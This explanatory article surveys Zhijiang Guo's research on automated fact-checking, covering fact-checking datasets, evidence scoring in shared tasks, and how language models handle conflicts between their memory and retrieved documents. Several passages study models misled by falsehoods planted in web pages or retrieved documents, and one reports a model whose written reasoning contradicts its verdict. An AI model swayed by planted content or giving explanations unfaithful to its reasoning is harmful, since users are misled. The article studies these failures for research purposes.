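# Zhijiang Guo's work on automated fact-checking and the factuality of language models

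## Who is Zhijiang Guo, and how does automated fact-checking work?

Zhijiang Guo (郭志江) is a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), or HKUST (Guangzhou). He works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Part of his research concerns automated fact-checking, in which a program takes a claim (a checkable statement about the world), looks for evidence and judges whether the evidence supports the claim. He also studies large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate text.

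Guo's home page lists a first degree from Sun Yat-sen University and a doctorate, finished in 2020, from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, where Wei Lu supervised him. He worked there on structured prediction, according to his biography on Underline, a site for conference talks. A structured prediction program outputs a whole structure, such as a tree or graph representing a sentence, instead of a single label. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge with Andreas Vlachos, who had earlier helped define fact-checking as a computing problem. After Cambridge he joined Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, an industrial research group, and in spring 2025 he took up the assistant professorship in Guangzhou.

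*Prospective Students and Visitors*, a web page for people thinking of joining Guo's group, describes how his research has changed. Early on he worked mainly on semantics, particularly Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph. More recently he has moved to "knowledge and reasoning" in LLMs. He divides knowledge into external knowledge, which a system retrieves, and internal knowledge, which the model holds. He lists his fact-checking datasets under knowledge, along with Pinocchio, a test of the facts that models store, and work on conflicts between the two kinds of knowledge. Only two of the eleven selected publications on his home page deal directly with factual claims, and most of the others are about reasoning, mathematics or code.

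Guo's public record consists of papers (nearly all with several co-authors), his web pages, and his part in running FEVER, a series of workshops on fact extraction and verification. He is one of ten editors of the *Proceedings of the Ninth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop (FEVER)* (2026), held in Rabat in March 2026. Web searches in English and Chinese found no interview, essay or signed statement by him on AI risk or policy. The nearest thing is the abstract of a March 2024 talk, HKUST(GZ)'s *Towards Better Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), which hopefully describes LLMs as "the next-generation computation platform" and does not mention what might go wrong.

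### From a statement to a verdict

Newspapers and specialist organisations such as PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, do most fact-checking by hand, and a single claim can take a professional several hours or days. In 2014 Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed splitting the job into steps that a program could attempt one at a time. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, which a journal published the following year, turned this into a fuller framework. An earlier survey had left out both ends of the job, the choice of what to check and the explanation of the result. With those added there are four steps: claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. (The survey counts three stages, with the verdict and the justification as two halves of the last.)

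The survey's example comes from the first presidential debate of 2020, on September 29. Donald Trump said he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Barack Obama and Joe Biden had "brought back nothing".

A person or program first has to pick that sentence out of the debate. Many claim-detection systems look for *check-worthy* claims, those the general public would want to know the truth of, such as "over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January" but not "water is wet". But what people want to know differs between groups and changes over time. Guo and colleagues point out that most people may see little need to check a falsehood that harms only a small group. They also note that journalists tend to trust stories from male sources more, so a program that learns from journalists' choices may do the same. Under a narrower test, a claim only has to be *checkable* with readily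 available evidence. "I woke up at 7 am today" fails because nobody can collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful" fails because it is a matter of taste. Trump's sentence passes both tests. Since no one could look up evidence for every post on a social network, systems at this step usually work without it and rely on a statement's wording and how it spreads.

Evidence retrieval then looks for information beyond the claim itself, in news articles, encyclopedias, tables or images. Several early systems skipped this step and predicted whether a claim was true from its phrasing, or from details such as who had made it. Such a system can learn how dubious claims tend to be worded, but it has no way to catch a well-written falsehood, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Systems that do retrieve evidence often search in two stages. A fast method ranks a large collection by similarity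 to the claim, and a slower model then re-ranks the best candidates. Systems can also search databases of facts, but even the largest is incomplete, so a fact's absence from one is only weak evidence that it is false.

Most researchers treat verdict prediction as textual entailment, the task of deciding whether a claim follows from the evidence, is contradicted by it, or neither, assuming the evidence is correct. When several documents bear on one claim, the crude solution is to join them into a single text, while later systems use a separate component to combine them. Some datasets have two labels, many have three (supported, refuted, not enough evidence), and one that kept the rating scales of its source fact-checking sites has as many as 27 for a single site.

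Justification production, the last step, explains how the evidence leads to the verdict. Showing only the retrieved passages is a weak justification, because the reader still has to guess how the system used them and what it assumed. The survey gives separate criteria for evaluating justifications, including whether they reflect the reasoning that actually produced the verdict.

### The 700,000 jobs

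Jacobson (2020), in *During debate, Donald Trump overstates manufacturing job gains*, checked the statement for PolitiFact the day after the debate. Jacobson used monthly employment figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, from January 2009, when Obama took office, to August 2020. Both presidents' records include a recession, so there are four numbers to choose from.

| Change in manufacturing jobs | Recession included | Recession left out |
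|---|---|---|
| Obama | −192,000 (whole tenure) | +916,000 (from the low point in 2010) |
| Trump | −237,000 (to August 2020) | about +450,000 (up to the pandemic) |

The first half of the claim is easy to check, since neither of Trump's numbers is close to 700,000. The verdict on the second half, "brought back nothing", depends on the starting date. Manufacturing lost jobs under Obama if the count starts in January 2009, which supports the claim, but it gained 916,000 if the count starts in 2010, which refutes it.

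Jacobson chose 2010 for consistency. Trump can show a gain only if he leaves out the pandemic, so Obama's record should leave out the Great Recession. That seems right, but it is a judgment about fairness that employment data can't settle. Counting both recessions would be just as consistent, and then both presidents show a loss, with Trump's the larger. Obama's gain of 916,000 also took about seven years, or roughly 130,000 a year, which is not far from Trump's pace before the pandemic. Comparing yearly rates therefore favors Obama less than comparing totals does.

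PolitiFact rated the whole statement False. With January 2009 as the starting point, one half would have been wrong and the other arguably right, and the statement might have earned a milder rating on PolitiFact's graded scale. Guo and colleagues are wary of in-between ratings for this reason. "Half true" often means that a sentence combines a true claim and a false one, and in their survey they suggest splitting the two before anyone assigns a label. Splitting would help here, though it wouldn't settle which starting date to use.

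The survey reproduces only PolitiFact's short summary of the check, which includes the 916,000 figure but omits the loss of 192,000. If a program used that summary as its evidence, Jacobson would already have made the decision for it. With the full employment series, the program would have to pick a starting month and give a reason for the choice. The survey lists a related problem among its open challenges, which is that a true statement can still mislead through a carefully chosen period or a technicality. Its example is "I have never lost a game of chess", which is true of anyone who has never played.

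### Why "supported" and not "true"

Most automated systems treat some source as reliable, such as Wikipedia or the results of a search engine. The survey therefore defines *evidence* as information that a system can retrieve from the trusted source, and *veracity* as coherence with that evidence. A program with access only to Wikipedia cannot count factory workers itself, so if it labels a claim "true", this means at most that the claim is consistent with Wikipedia.

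This is why "supported" and "refuted" are preferred to "true" and "false". In many systems nothing assesses the evidence itself, and Guo and colleagues think it "dangerous" to make stronger claims about the world on that basis. "Not enough evidence" applies when the source doesn't address the claim. The labels also don't cover motive, so a fact-check can find that a claim is wrong, but not whether the person who made it was lying or mistaken.

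Under this definition, a verdict holds only for a particular source and date. CNN's *Trump makes false claims about his record on manufacturing and coal jobs* (2020), which checks a similar line from a speech Trump gave in Ohio the week before the debate, puts the gain up to February 2020 at 483,000 jobs, while PolitiFact puts it at about 450,000. Both are far short of 700,000, so either figure refutes Trump's claim. If he had said 480,000, CNN's figure would have supported him, but a strict reader using PolitiFact's would have refuted him. With figures up to August, when manufacturing was down 237,000 jobs, neither source would have supported a claim of any gain.

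According to the survey, trustworthy sources sometimes contradict each other, and researchers at the time mostly avoided this problem by relying on a single authority. One remedy it mentions is to measure how far sources agree with one another or with established facts. This helps with an isolated bad source, but much less when many sources have copied the same error. For practical use, journalists, automated methods or both will likely still have to select the evidence, according to the survey. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, draws on government tables and legal documents.

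### What language models add

LLMs can now attempt all of these steps, but researchers still test each step separately. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) ranks 16 models on claim extraction, evidence retrieval and justification, using four of those models as judges. Some of its claims come from FEVEROUS, a dataset that Guo helped to build. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest that also follows the verification pipeline. The 2026 tasks include checking claims about numbers and dates, such as the one about 700,000 jobs, and writing a complete fact-checking article.

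LLMs did change where the evidence can come from. The survey already mentions a 2020 experiment whose only source was what BERT, an early language model, had stored in its weights. Guo and colleagues objected that such a system is likely to pass on biases from its training and cannot justify a verdict, since it has no evidence to show.

*Parametric knowledge*, or memory, is the usual name for what a model stores in its weights during training. *Contextual knowledge* is what the model receives in its input. Guo's web page calls them internal and external knowledge. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey with Guo as one of the corresponding authors, counts the user's prompt, the earlier dialogue and any retrieved documents as context. An LLM that answers a question about factory jobs from the question alone is using parametric knowledge. If the user pastes in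 the employment table, it has contextual knowledge too.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates the pasting. A search component fetches documents for the question and adds them to the input, without changing the model's weights. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes this as a very common way to make up for gaps in a model's memory. In the jobs example, a model whose training text ended in February 2020 could have stored the gains under Trump, but not the losses that came after. Fetching the later figures fills that gap, but it also creates a knowledge conflict, because the document now contradicts the model's memory.

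*Factuality* is the degree to which generated statements agree with established facts. Definitions of *hallucination* vary. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word for "plausible yet incorrect statements" that a model produces when it guesses. *HalluLens* (2025) has a stricter definition, in which a hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the training data or the user's input, regardless of whether it is true. Under this definition, a model that repeats an outdated figure from its training data makes a factual error but does not hallucinate.

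The distinction helps people repair a model, since the two faults need different remedies. It is less useful to fact-checkers, who can compare a statement with evidence but can rarely see what a model was trained on. For fact-checking, it is more practical to use the wider sense of hallucination, which is generated content that is false or unsupported but presented as fact.

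## What makes a fact-check explainable and its evaluation realistic?

Journalists publish their reasoning with their verdicts partly because a verdict alone often fails to persuade people. Explanations are even more important for automated systems, because users usually can't see how a neural network reached its answer. Guo and colleagues use three criteria for justifications in their survey. *Readability* is how accessible a justification is to people, *plausibility* is how convincing it is, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the verdict.

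An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a program has learned that claims containing the word "nothing" are usually refuted. It labels Trump's statement about manufacturing jobs "refuted" for that reason, then generates a paragraph about employment figures. The paragraph may be readable, convincing and even correct, but it doesn't describe how the program reached its verdict, and the program will go wrong on the next true claim with "nothing" in it. FEVER, a 2018 dataset of claims that annotators made by altering Wikipedia sentences, contains such giveaway words, and they largely determined the predictions of models trained on it. A faithful explanation is useful even when the verdict is wrong, because a reader can spot the mistake.

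### Attention, rules and summaries

Guo and colleagues judge three common kinds of justification by these criteria, and none does well on all of them. Some systems highlight the words with the highest *attention* weights, the numbers that control how much each word contributes to the network's computation. The highlighted words may not be the ones the model relied on, because experiments have shown that deleting some highly weighted words leaves the prediction unchanged, while some words with low weights are crucial. The highlighting also means little to anyone who doesn't know how the model works.

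Logical rules avoid this problem. A rule-based system derives its verdict from if-then rules and a database of facts, and the derivation is the explanation. But such a system can only check claims that fit the form subject, relation, object (London, city in, UK), and only if the database contains the relevant facts. "Obama and Biden brought back nothing" doesn't fit the form, and no database contains the fair starting date.

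Generated summaries are the easiest to read, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the system reached its verdict, so they can be persuasive without being faithful to that process. A model that writes new sentences instead of copying them from its sources can also hallucinate, so the justification may rest on facts missing from the evidence. Guo and colleagues have a more practical objection to one early system, which is of little use because it needs a journalist's finished fact-check as input.

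Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Human judges struggle to tell a faithful explanation from a highly plausible unfaithful one, so their ratings mostly capture plausibility. A better test is to remove the parts of the input that the explanation treats as unimportant and check whether the prediction stays the same. The survey left the problem open, and it persists. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model checking the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model had the right sentence in its input and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it gave the verdict "supported".

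In ReRead, a 2023 system, Xuming Hu, Guo and co-authors apply the same criteria to the choice of evidence. They trained one component to select sentences that the verdict depends on and that people find convincing, and another to reread those sentences and judge the claim. These sentences should be a better guide to the verdict than ones picked for their similarity to the claim. By the survey's standard, the justification is still weak because the system only shows passages.

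### From Wikipedia sentences to real claims

Guo has helped build several datasets for training and testing fact-checking systems. FEVER had 185,445 claims, with evidence only from Wikipedia's running text. FEVEROUS (2021), by Rami Aly, Guo and co-authors, has 87,026 claims and adds evidence from Wikipedia's tables, so a system may have to combine a sentence with a table cell. The baseline, a simple system supplied for comparison, got both the evidence and the verdict right for only 18% of claims. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia, as they had for FEVER, so the claims don't much resemble those made by politicians or Facebook users.

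CHEF (2022), by Hu, Guo and co-authors, used 10,000 real claims in Chinese, when most work in the field was on English. Real claims brought problems that claims written for a dataset don't have. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022), Max Glockner, Yufang Hou and Iryna Gurevych argued that realistic evidence must be sufficient for the verdict and must not be leaked from the fact-check itself. They found leaked evidence for most of the misinformation claims in one dataset built from web searches.

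*Temporal leakage* means that the evidence attached to a claim was published after the claim. If someone makes a claim in January and the dataset attaches a page from March, that page may well be a news report that the claim is false. A system can then score well by copying the answer, which it couldn't have done in January, when people needed the check.

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) built *AVeriTeC* to fix this and two other faults: claims that make no sense without the original article, and evidence too thin to support the verdict. By their comparison, CHEF has sufficient evidence but has the other two faults, so Guo was partly correcting his own earlier work. AVeriTeC contains 4,568 real claims in English that 50 fact-checking organisations had already checked.

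An annotator first rewrites each claim so that it can be understood on its own. For instance, "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" becomes a claim about Nigeria. A second annotator breaks the journalist's reasoning into questions, answers them from web pages older than the claim, without using the fact-checking article as evidence, and gives a verdict. A third annotator, who sees only the claim and the questions and answers, gives another verdict and writes a justification. If the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat the work, and if they differ again, the claim is discarded. A fourth label, *conflicting evidence/cherry-picking*, supplements the usual three and covers claims on which sources disagree and technically true statements that mislead.

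When a second set of annotators redid 100 claims, their verdicts agreed with the first set's at κ = 0.619 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This version of κ sets chance agreement at one in four because there are four labels, so the two sets gave the same verdict for about 71 of the 100 claims.

The written justifications don't solve the problem of faithfulness. In AVeriTeC's baseline, one neural network predicts the verdict and another writes the justification from the claim and the evidence, without the verdict as input. Adding the verdict didn't improve the scores. The scoring rewards justifications that resemble a human annotator's, but they can't describe the reasoning behind the verdict, because that took place in a different network.

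### One claim, from questions to verdict

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from the dataset. In November 2020, US congressman Morgan Griffith claimed, "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years."

The annotators asked what total US emissions were in 2007, and found 7,371 million metric tons. They asked when emissions dropped, and found that they were down to 6,472.3 million in 2017. They also asked whether emissions rose after 2017, and found a source estimating that carbon dioxide emissions went up by 3.4% in 2018, after three years of decline. The first two answers support the claim and the third counts against it, so the verdict is conflicting evidence/cherry-picking.

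That is debatable. Emissions fell by 12% between 2007 and 2017, and even if all greenhouse gases had risen by 3.4% in 2018, they would still have been about 9% below the 2007 level, which seems to fit the label "supported". But in late 2020, "previous years" might mean the most recent ones, and the annotators had only one figure for those, which showed a rise. They didn't ask about 2019. The question format makes this gap easy to see, which a bare label would not, but the verdict still depends on which questions the annotators thought to ask.

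### Scoring the evidence

A system can get verdicts right without checking anything. Journalists mostly pick dubious statements, so 61% of the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set are refuted, and a program that always answers "refuted" is right 61% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 53.2% without evidence, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025). With evidence, an open system called HerO reached 75.2%. Two sets of human annotators agree only about 71% of the time, so it is hard to say what a much higher score would mean.

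The *AVeriTeC score* therefore counts a verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence. To decide that, a program compares the system's question-answer pairs with the annotators'. METEOR, a measure of word overlap, gives every possible match a similarity between 0 and 1. An algorithm then matches the two sets one to one so that the total is as high as possible, and divides by the number of annotators' pairs:

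$$u = \frac{1}{|Y|}\,\max_{X} \sum_{\hat{y}} \sum_{y \in Y} f(\hat{y}, y)\, X(\hat{y}, y)$$

Here *Y* is the set of annotators' pairs, *f* is the METEOR similarity, and *X* is 1 for matched pairs and 0 otherwise. If the annotators wrote three pairs and the best matches score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the evidence score is 0.3. The usual cutoff is 0.25, so this evidence would pass, and the system would get a point if its verdict was right. If the evidence scored below the cutoff, the system would get no point even if its verdict was right.

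Word overlap turned out to be a poor test of evidence. On claims that two sets of annotators worked on, their question-answer pairs scored only 0.22 against each other on average, so a typical careful human would have missed the cutoff. For a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator looked up the country's rank in Africa and another its consumption per person, and both may be valid ways to reach the same verdict. Giving a high score to wrong evidence is a worse error. This happened in the 2024 contest built on AVeriTeC, where one system's evidence scored well because its wording was similar to the reference, even though its numbers were different and contradicted it. Human raters also judged 278 samples of evidence from that contest, and the automatic score had almost no correlation (0.005) with their ratings of coverage, meaning how much of the reference evidence a system had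 found.

Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* that the organisers switched to Ev2R for 2025. In this method, a language model splits the reference evidence into single facts and checks how many of them the system's evidence supports. The correlation with human ratings rose, at least in a sample of 198, to about 0.40 for coverage and 0.24 for relevance. That is a real improvement, but it leaves most of the variation in human ratings unexplained.

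The switch also changed the teams' ranking. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning team's paper, reports both scores for five systems. The system with the best old score, 0.49, has the worst new score, 0.20, and the winner would have come fourth under the old score. Small differences between systems therefore mean little. The broad order is more trustworthy, since human ratings put the teams in roughly the same order as the official score in both years, presumably because some of the noise averages out over many claims.

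### Three contests

These contests, or shared tasks, are the main public record of how well systems check claims like those in AVeriTeC. Guo co-wrote the report on the first but not those on the next two. In 2024 most of the leading teams relied on large commercial models, which are expensive for fact-checking organisations and change without notice. In 2025 the organisers allowed only models whose weights anyone can download, and systems had to run on a single graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim.

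The 2026 contest used AVerImaTeC (2025), a dataset by Rui Cao, Guo and co-authors that applies the same method to claims with images. It has 1,297 claims, and agreement on verdicts was κ = 0.742, according to *Publications*, the list on Guo's website. Checking such a claim often means finding where a picture first appeared. Fact-checkers used reverse image search for about two thirds of the test claims, according to *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

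| Contest | Test claims | Evidence scoring | Cutoff | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2,200, text | word overlap | 0.25 | 11% | 63% |
| 2025 | 1,000, text | facts covered | 0.5 | 20% | 33% |
| 2026 | 352, text and images | facts covered, images matched | 0.3 | 11% | 55% |

The drop from 63% to 33% came with new claims and stricter scoring, so it doesn't mean that systems got worse. Under the old scoring, the best 2025 system would have scored 49%. The use of small models doesn't seem to fully explain the drop either. When the organisers replaced the winning system's small open model with GPT-4o, the score fell to 27%, although nobody had tuned the system for GPT-4o. In 2026, 78% of the test claims were refuted, so finding the evidence was probably a bigger obstacle than choosing the label.

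Systems rarely detect when evidence is missing or mixed. The 2024 winner scored 12% on "not enough evidence" claims and 19% on conflicting ones, and no system in 2025 scored above 10% on either. Some teams stopped predicting these labels. That loses few points in a contest where the two labels cover 6% of the claims, but it would be a serious fault in practice, because such a system gives a firm verdict on every claim, even when the evidence doesn't support one.

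Charts are a separate difficulty. ClimateViz (2025), which Guo also co-authored, tests how well models check claims against scientific charts about the climate. The best models scored 76.2 to 77.8%, while humans scored 89.3 and 92.7%. Those models date from early 2025 at the latest, so the figures are weak evidence of the current gap.

### How realistic is AVeriTeC?

AVeriTeC removes much, but not all, of the leakage that Glockner, Hou and Gurevych criticised. When annotators couldn't find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-check, which can be days later, and Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong. About 6% of answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had published on the same claim earlier. That seems fair, as a real system could find the earlier article too.

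The 2024 contest had a more serious leak. The organisers gave participants a collection of web documents for each claim, but for some of the 1,215 newest claims a date error let in later pages, including journalists' fact-checks of those claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the ranking hardly changed and one system that searched Google on its own also did better on the newer claims. But the other two systems known to have used Google did slightly worse on those claims, while most of the leading systems that used the organisers' documents did better, one of them by ten points, as one would expect if the leaked pages helped a little.

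It is harder to say whether the evidence is realistic, because the annotators had the finished fact-check in front of them and followed its links, so they knew what to look for. Akhtar and colleagues compared ways of searching Google for evidence on 20 claims. Searching for the claim alone turned up complete evidence for 6 of them, machine-written questions for 9, and the annotators' questions for 16. The full set of queries behind the organisers' collection, some of which drew on the annotators' answers, found it for 19, and the organisers then added the annotators' own sources. Systems that use the collection are therefore searching pages that are sure to include the answer, except where a page failed to download, whereas the web may not contain the answer on the day a rumour starts.

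The problem in Glockner and colleagues' title, missing counter-evidence, mostly remains in AVeriTeC. Journalists had managed to check every claim in the dataset, and its creators discarded those on which annotators couldn't agree, so it probably contains few rumours that nobody could yet refute. Some claims also make sense only with the reasoning behind them. To refute "COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks", a checker has to know that the worry is about a shark-derived chemical needed to make the vaccines. AVeriTeC doesn't guarantee that this reasoning is available, but it records who made each claim, so a system can at least look for the reasoning.

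Pavlíček and colleagues measured how much an easy search inflates a system's accuracy. They had a small open model check the same 293 claims, from AVeriTeC and two versions of FEVER, once with small collections built from the annotators' evidence and once with the full collections. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections. Even with the small ones, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims, and for 33 of these the complete evidence was in the model's input. The model itself abstained in 15 of those 33 cases, and in the other 18 it gave a firm verdict that an automatic check overturned. More elaborate search strategies took two to nine times as many model calls and brought no consistent gain.

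## What do language models know, and what do they do when evidence contradicts them?

Claims from a fact-checking dataset, given without their evidence, test which facts a language model can recall. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build the Pinocchio benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know About Facts?*, on which Guo is last author. Pinocchio reuses claims from FEVEROUS and CHEF, which makes it the most direct link between Guo's work on fact-checking and his work on the factuality of language models.

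Ten students rewrote 20,713 claims as questions, such as "Was Savages exclusively a German film?" The model sees no evidence and has to answer Yes, No or Not Sure Enough. There are seven tasks:

| Task | Source of the claims | Questions | Most common answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining several facts | FEVER | 3,332 | 33.3% (Yes or No) | 53.6% |
| Facts from tables and text | FEVEROUS | 3,944 | 49.5% (No) | 44.8% |
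| Wording meant to mislead | Symmetric, FM2 | 1,736 | 53.1% (No) | 67.4% |
| Facts that change | VitaminC | 3,296 | 57.6% (Yes) | 37.4% |
| Claims spread online | PolitiFact | 3,582 | 55.5% (No) | 50.4% |
| Health and science | PubHealth, SciFact | 2,608 | 44.3% (Yes) | 38.7% |
| 27 languages | XFact, CHEF | 2,215 | 38.3% (No) | 41.3% |

Two authors checked 210 questions and judged 92.4% of the labels correct. When the students relabelled samples of each other's questions, they agreed 85.6% of the time. The labels are decent, but if about one in thirteen is wrong, even a perfect model would score only about 92%.

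GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had the best average, 47.0% across four ways of prompting. (The table gives its scores for one of them, in which the prompt contained worked examples.) The paper doesn't compare this with a program that always answers No, but its label counts are enough to work out the score:

$$\frac{1{,}111+1{,}953+921+1{,}043+1{,}987+715+848}{20{,}713}=\frac{8{,}578}{20{,}713}\approx 41.4\%$$

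So the best model's accuracy was less than six points above that of always answering No. A program that gave the most common answer for each task would get 47.7% by a similar calculation. Accuracy slightly understates the model's performance here. On F1, which penalises ignoring any of the three labels, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 44.8, while always answering No would score about 20. The model showed some knowledge on these questions, but not much.

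The model's scores fell as questions required more facts, and were 5.5 points lower on average when the evidence for the original claim included tables. It did better on outdated facts than on updated ones, as expected of a model whose training text stops at a certain date. Revising its answers after feedback raised its accuracy from 43.3% to 46.0% on a sample of 1,400 questions.

### What "not sure enough" measures

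Pinocchio changes the source datasets' label "not enough evidence" to "Not Sure Enough", so a label that described the evidence now describes the model. The two labels don't always fit the same question. One of the paper's own worked examples is "Did Don Bradman retire from soccer?" The answer in the example explains that Bradman played cricket and not soccer, then concludes "Not Sure Enough", although its reasoning contains no uncertainty. A model with correct information about Bradman could reasonably answer "No" and be marked wrong.

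The correct label is Yes or No for 17,105 of the questions in Pinocchio, or 83%, so a model that doesn't know the answer to one of them gets no credit for saying so. Pinocchio therefore can't show whether a model can recognize the limits of its knowledge.

Removing the evidence also removes the date. One question is whether gas prices have gone up 99 percent "since Obama became president", and the answer depends on the month. The missing date probably matters most for the changing facts from VitaminC, where an older version of a Wikipedia article may refute a claim that a newer version supports. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 20 points lower there than it would have by always answering Yes, and some of that gap may come from this flaw in the test.

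Those scores are also three years old. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) let the model choose the subjects. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote roughly a million encyclopedia articles without looking anything up. It started with the engineer Vannevar Bush and followed the links in its own articles. Another language model then compared claims from a random sample with Wikipedia and selected websites. The evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and was insufficient for 30.5%.

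The 47% and 68% figures are not directly comparable, because GPT-5-mini's claims were whatever came up in articles it wrote itself, while Pinocchio's came from people who were altering facts or checking rumours. Still, a refutation rate of 1.2% is impressive for a small model working from memory.

Here too, "insufficient" means that the evidence found doesn't settle the claim. Wikipedia supported four of ten claims in the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and didn't settle the other six. The wider set of websites supported five of those six. Saeed and Razniewski describe the model's main failure as "silence, not error", which seems too generous. If a model invents a detail about an obscure person, the detail will usually count as insufficient, because nobody has published a refutation. Support fell from 94% for articles one link away from Bush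 to 56% for those six links away, but the audit doesn't show how much of the drop comes from true facts that are rarely documented and how much from invention.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

In their survey, Xu and colleagues divide knowledge conflicts into three types. The most studied type is *context-memory conflict*, for example when the later employment figures contradict a model's memory of job gains under Trump.

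The survey gives two main causes of conflict between a document and a model's memory. The world may have changed since training, in which case the document is right, or someone may have planted a falsehood in a web page or a conversation, in which case the memory is right.

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether models follow evidence that contradicts their memory. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues replaced names in a passage with other names and found that models mostly answered from memory. A year later Chen and colleagues found that models mostly followed the passages. They suggested that swapping names had made Longpre's passages less coherent, and noted that their own models read several passages instead of one. Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models readily accept contrary evidence if it is coherent and convincing, but favor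 their memory when some of the evidence agrees with it.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, confirmed this for twelve models. They took questions that a model could already answer, supplied false evidence, and calculated a memorization ratio:

$$M_R=\frac{\text{original answers}}{\text{original answers}+\text{answers matching the false evidence}}$$

With only the false evidence, every model's ratio was below 50%. Adding a second passage that matched the model's memory raised every ratio above 50%. Both teams call this confirmation bias, but it may not be a fault, since keeping an existing belief is reasonable when the evidence is evenly split. The effect of order is harder to defend. When the false passage came last, the ratio was 56% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 39% for the largest, so the larger model was easier to mislead.

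Some remedies make the model follow the document. Context-aware decoding, for example, compares the probability of each next word with and without the document and amplifies the difference. Other remedies favor the model's memory, for example by instructing the model to be wary of misinformation and check the document against what it remembers. A third approach gives the user two answers, one from each source. Xu and colleagues point out that the first two have contradictory goals, because each is built on an assumption about which source is wrong. That seems to me the central problem with this literature. No fixed preference can be right both when the document contains an updated table and when it contains a planted lie, and telling these cases apart is itself a fact-checking task.

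More recent work makes a universal fix look less likely. According to *Task Matters* (2025), the effect of a conflict depends on how much knowledge the task needs, and blindly following the context can be especially harmful when a model is grading other models' output. The survey had also reported hopeful results from switching off some *attention heads*, the parts of a network that carry information between words. The idea was that some heads seemed to draw on memory and others on context. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites later experiments in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly, so adjusting a single head may not work reliably.

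Images can also conflict with the language patterns a model has learned. DaID (2026), by Yebo Wu, Guo and co-authors, reduces hallucination in image-text models by strengthening signals from a layer that attends to the image and weakening those from a layer dominated by those patterns.

### When the documents contradict each other

*Inter-context conflict* is a contradiction within the model's input. If a search returns different figures for manufacturing jobs from CNN and PolitiFact, the model has to choose one, combine them or report both. The usual causes are misinformation and old pages that turn up alongside new ones.

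Guo and colleagues' fact-checking survey raised this problem of disagreeing sources, and the later survey cites it on where such conflicts come from. Widely copied errors can mislead language models too. In experiments that Xu and colleagues review, models favored the answer that appeared in the most documents and evidence that matched their memory. They relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and often ignored things people look for, such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

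Remedies include training a separate model to detect contradictions, giving the language model tools such as a search engine, and rephrasing the question to find more varied passages. Rephrasing works best against a few planted pages.

Most of the experiments in the survey used artificial conflicts. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) introduces CONFACT, a dataset of real claims for which a search returns documents on both sides, from sources of varying credibility. The paper starts with 3,180 claims, 566 of them from AVeriTeC, and selects those with opposing documents. It keeps only claims that fact-checkers clearly judged true or false, leaving out those AVeriTeC labels "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". CONFACT therefore tests whether a system can find the right answer despite bad sources, but not whether it can recognise a dispute that the evidence leaves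 open. *CoVer* (2026), a claim-verification system, uses CONFACT as its main test of resolving conflicts. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) introduces a similar dataset, RAGuard, in which the retrieved documents can mislead without stating anything plainly false.

DebateQA (2026), by Rongwu Xu, Guo and co-authors, contains 2,941 debatable questions with no single right answer. The twelve models tested on it were generally good at recognising a dispute but varied widely in how many perspectives they covered, according to Guo's author page in the ACL Anthology.

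The problem takes new forms in AI agents. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the survey's categories to describe an agent whose saved memories contradict its written instructions for a task. This is inter-context conflict, because the memories and the instructions both reach the model as text in its input.

### When the memory contradicts itself

A model might answer yes to both "Did manufacturing jobs increase under Trump?" and "Did manufacturing employment fall under Trump?" This is *intra-memory conflict*, in which the model's answer depends on how the question is worded.

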